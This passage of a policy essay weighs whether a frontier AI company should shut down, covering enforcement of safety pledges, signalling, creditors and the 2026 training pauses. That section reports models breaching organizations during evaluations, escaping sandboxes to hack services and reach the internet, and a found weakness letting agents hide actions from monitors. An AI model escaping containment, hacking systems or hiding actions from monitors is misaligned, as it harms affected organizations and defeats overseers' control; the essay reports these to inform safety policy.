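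The penalty is also small. If delaying a new model costs a company $1 billion a month, the maximum fine for one violation would equal the cost of about 43 minutes of delay.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators impose much larger fines and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This comes closest to outside enforcement with real penalties. But the act mainly governs models that companies offer in Europe, so it may not cover one that an American company keeps for its own use.

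The promise Pace wanted from employees would be hard to enforce in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. The state does not let employers forbid their staff to join or start a competitor. A company can sue a former employee for taking trade secrets, but not for leaving with a good understanding of how to build frontier models and raising money to build them again.

Lawmakers could close the main gap by requiring a regulator's consent before a developer weakens its framework. A company could also bind itself by placing several billion dollars with an independent trustee, who would have to give the money away if METR found that the company had trained or released a model past an agreed limit. Changing the terms would require the trustee's consent. That promise would pass all four tests if the limit was clear and the sum was larger than the profit from crossing it. Without such an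 arrangement, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic stop saying it is "committed" to a safeguard and say that it intends to adopt one.

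## Shutting the company down

A company that warns the public, lobbies for a halt and stays behind the frontier is still building AI. In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 15, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that a frontier company, no matter which, should go further and close. It would announce that nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe, and that it doesn't want to be responsible for building the thing that kills everyone.

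Dickens first addresses the usual defense that someone else would build the technology anyway. He doubts this would remain true if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business over the danger. Governments would see that the company meant what it said, and rivals that claim they would slow down if others did would learn that coordination might be possible. The company's own safety research would end, but he thinks such research does little to reduce the risk, and that much useful work needs no frontier model. He can hardly think of a worse excuse for risking everyone's life than the fear that investors would sue. He challenges people who think a company should close someday, but not now, to say under what conditions it should close, how anyone would know those conditions had been met, and why we should trust the company to act on them.

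He doesn't expect a closure to solve the whole problem, and he sees almost no chance that any company will close. He wrote the post to say publicly what a company ought to do. So the low odds don't count against his argument, but he does need to be right about what a closure would achieve.

### What a closure would signal

Critics dismiss many of the companies' warnings as marketing. They could not dismiss a closure that way, because it would cost the founders and investors far more than Jacob Coxon lost by giving up his shares.

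People might still misread a shutdown. In the comments on *A frontier AI company should shut down*, one reader expected the public to think the company was making excuses because it couldn't win. Another asked why a company that believed in coordination would stop alone, and a third answered that its sacrifice could give the others something to rally around. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* recounts how the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models soon after the company called for a slowdown. A closure that June might therefore have looked like surrender.

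By December these doubts were weaker. One commenter had thought a closure would matter only if people could see other, visceral signs of danger, and the Hugging Face break-in in July was such a sign. Anthropic had also completed the largest initial public offering on record, which made it harder to claim that the company was closing because it had lost.

A rival could still use the announcement to its advantage. One commenter imagined another chief executive telling investors the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, but that his own company had a new safety technique.

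The earlier example shows how strong the signal would have to be. A company that competes and makes its rivals slightly safer brings the total risk to 27.75 percent. If it closes, the risk is 30 percent, unless the closure leads to a joint halt, which would lower it to 5 percent. With a probability *s* that it does, the total is:

(1 − *s*) × 30% + *s* × 5%

This equals 27.75 percent when *s* is 9 percent. If the company would otherwise stay and lobby, with a 10 percent chance of bringing about a halt, staying lowers the risk to about 25.5 percent. A closure would then need about an 18 percent chance of success to match that.

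A commenter on *Planning for extreme AI risks* tentatively guessed that there was a 15 percent chance the important actors would listen if the leading company closed, especially if it also demonstrated the danger. The commenter expected everyone to ignore a company that wasn't in the lead. The 15 percent guess can't settle the matter, because it falls between the two thresholds and because actors who listened might not stop.

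The same commenter noticed that if a closure matters only when the leading company closes, someone who wants a closure might have a reason to help the most conscientious company get ahead. That would be one more argument for racing, and it would hold only if the company closed once it was in the lead and had the most to lose.

### How much time a closure would buy

Even if nobody heeded the signal, the company's rivals would need time to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, closing one company would gain a few months at most, and if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all closed, the Chinese companies would catch up within about a year. A LessWrong commenter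 had guessed five to ten years. Amodei's figures are also an opinion, which he gave while arguing that a six-week delay was a large sacrifice.

But a company's lead measures how fast rivals can follow it, not how fast they would move without it. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. This shows that a capable rival can reproduce an idea within about four months of learning that it works. We don't know how long DeepSeek would have needed to find the idea and commit to it alone. If breakthroughs come from a few people, shutting down the leading company could delay its rivals by much longer than its lead, but nobody has tested this.

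The delay also depends on where those people go. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and within days nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He soon returned. One of Dickens's readers took this as proof that an attempt to shut down an AI company fails, though the board had not voted to close OpenAI. The episode does show how quickly a company's staff can offer their skills to someone else. If Anthropic closed and its best researchers moved to Google, the closure might even speed up the race.

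Another commenter replied that surprisingly few people really understand how to build these systems, so Anthropic's researchers would slow the field down if they refused to make models more capable. But closing the company can't force them to refuse. They would have to agree with its reasons for closing, and some might instead start companies to fill the gap in the market.

The government might not let the technology disappear either. A commenter expected officials to demand the company's models, chips and research on national security grounds and pass them to a better-connected rival. Someone else thought there was perhaps an even chance this wouldn't happen, and doubted officials could build an organization as good at developing AI as the existing companies.

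### What would happen to safety research

A company that shut down would lose its influence on the rest of the industry. Amodei gives an example of Anthropic's influence. When job candidates say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may say whatever they think their new employer wants to hear. If this works as Amodei says, shutting Anthropic down would end this benefit.

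The loss of research would probably be smaller. Dickens points out that researchers can study existing models, and that a closed company could negotiate access to its rivals' new ones. He also thinks some of the hardest problems are philosophical, so engineers can't solve them by experimenting on a larger model. Evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic study the newest models without building any, which partly supports his view. But the evaluators depend on the companies' permission, and a company with no product would have little to offer in exchange for access.

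It might have money, however. Dickens suggests that a company could spend everything it has on safety research and global coordination before closing. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That would pay for 26 years of research at $5 billion a year, if Anthropic were free to spend it that way.

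### Shareholders and creditors

Fear of shareholder lawsuits is a weak reason not to close. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law allows to pursue more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law generally accepts the directors' decision if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could approve of it. Directors who closed the company because they believed its next model might kill everyone would have a good defense.

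Investors also knew about the danger when they bought, because Anthropic told them that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. They would probably lack the votes to prevent a closure. A trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the directors, and the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) notes that Anthropic warned voting shareholders that they may find it difficult to replace directors.

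OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit appoints its board. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, and one of Dickens's readers doubted that it could win such a lawsuit. The law does much less for everyone else at risk. Anthropic's directors must consider the people affected by the company's conduct, but only stockholders can sue if the directors balance the competing interests badly.

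Creditors are a more serious obstacle. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. The cash it held in June and the $81 billion it raised in November total less than half of that. If it closed and couldn't pay, a bankruptcy court might sell its models to the highest bidder, possibly a rival.

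Several commenters suggested a weaker version of the proposal that avoids some of this: a company could stop training more capable models but keep selling the ones it has. The contracts cost Anthropic roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $67 billion. It could therefore pay for a time, though it has other costs and would lose customers as rivals improved. It would also keep its staff together and could use the spare computing power for safety research. One commenter warned that the company would have to limit reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Otherwise it might do more reinforcement learning instead, which he thought more likely to produce worrying behavior.

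No company of this size seems to have closed because its product was dangerous. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes founders who gave up a chatbot, a much smaller sacrifice. The closest example Dickens's readers could find among large companies was the clothing maker Patagonia, which stayed in business after its owners transferred 98 percent of its stock to a climate nonprofit in 2022.

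### The training pauses of 2026

The nearest thing to a test came when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In a post of August 31 it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two companies also stopped or delayed training on three other occasions:

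| Stop | Stated cause | What stopped | Length | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run on hold until August 28 | Resumed |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on October 1 |
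| Anthropic, November | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining | Still in force |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the August measures caused great cost and delays. Smaller training runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the escaped models had also hacked four other services. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" and of preparing for similar developments elsewhere. He was evidently not considering withdrawing OpenAI from the AI race.

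Early reports of the September pause, such as Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, linked it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on American government websites. OpenAI later said the cause was a configuration error that a research model had exploited. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified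 this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow, though smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also barred each new frontier model from helping to develop more capable ones for its first 14 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start. METR's staff inside the company might be able to check the dates but have no power over the decision.

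Rivals did not stop in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, though it had surely planned the release earlier. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, but they did not announce a delay of their own. Two days later, OpenAI agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

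This is some evidence against the hope that others will follow a company that stops. It isn't strong evidence, because a rival has little reason to change its plans for a pause that will end in days. Rivals also learned the details of the August pause late. OpenAI told Axios earlier that month that it was pausing some work, but didn't publish a full account until August 18. The pauses also don't show whether staff and customers would leave a company that closed, because nobody needs a new job or supplier during a short pause.

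They do show that a company can stop for a few weeks without ruining itself. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Part of the rise may have come from funds that had to buy the stock because it was joining a share index that day. But investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster, which weakens the claim that competition makes any pause too damaging.

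The same article reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company could stop all work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress (2 × 46/52). All these stops also concerned safeguards the companies thought they could improve. Dickens would have a company say it is stopping because nobody knows how to make the technology safe, and neither company stopped for that reason.

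### When a company should leave the race

Amodei has promised to stop if he no longer believes that people can build AI safely, and Joe Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out at some point, but neither answers Dickens's question about how anyone would know when that time had come. Joseph Rotblat knew it was time to leave the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb. An AI company needs a different kind of sign that it should stop.

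A measured level of danger is the most natural trigger for shutting down, because it is closest to the reason for stopping. Anthropic's old pledge to pause relied on such measurements, and they proved ambiguous. The measurement may also come too late. One of Dickens's readers suggested pausing when a company has an automated AI researcher. The reply was that such a system might build a superintelligence while officials were still working out what was happening.

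A failed safety test is easier to recognize, but a company can fix the particular fault and carry on, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, strengthens this trigger. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. METR could be that auditor for OpenAI and Anthropic if they agreed.

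If a rival credibly offered to stop, a company would have much less reason to continue, but a company that waits for every rival to make that offer may never have to stop.

The last possibility is for the company to commit to shutting down by a fixed date if there is no joint halt. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, regardless of how test results are interpreted. The Catholic bishops' permission for nuclear deterrence had no deadline, and 15 years later people were still arguing about whether it had expired. A date also gives the government time to prepare and the company a deadline for its lobbying. But a date stays fixed whatever happens, so it might force out the most careful company just before a treaty, or encourage a rival to block the treaty and wait for its competitor to shut down.

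A company could adapt a remedy from OpenAI's new monitoring rules. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. In the same way, the company could name a date after which it will stop training more capable models unless an independent body finds that its work still lowers the total risk. The date should come before March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

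### What a company owes if it stays

A company that won't close now should at least remain able to close later. One of Dickens's readers argued that any AI company about to sell shares should first adopt safeguards that keep a shutdown possible. Anthropic's voting structure helps preserve its ability to shut down, but its computing contracts make shutting down harder, because each long contract it can't cancel raises the cost of stopping. Joshua Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks* (Redwood Research, 2025) sets out plans for an imaginary responsible developer. One outcome it prepares for is "self-destruction," in which the developer willingly lets others overtake it. A real company could prepare for this by keeping money in reserve, signing shorter contracts and publishing the conditions under which it would shut down.

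The company should also meet the three conditions, but meeting them doesn't by itself make it permissible to continue. Suppose a man owns a dam above a town and believes it may burst. He puts up warning signs, asks the government to drain every dam in the valley and promises never to fill his higher than his neighbors fill theirs. If draining his dam would make the town safer, he must drain it, and his signs and petitions don't make up for refusing. If the water would run into a neighbor's weaker dam and probably break it, he may be right not to drain his until the government acts. Meanwhile, meeting the three conditions is part of what he owes the town.

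He may also be mistaken about his neighbor's dam. Keeping his own dam full would then be wrong, though less so if his promise kept the water lower than it would have been otherwise. Whether he has an excuse depends on how he made the mistake. We would blame him less if he had let an independent engineer inspect both dams, and more if he had relied on his own estimate while earning money from the reservoir. Even a company that meets all three conditions needs an independent review of what would happen if it closed, because none of the conditions requires one.
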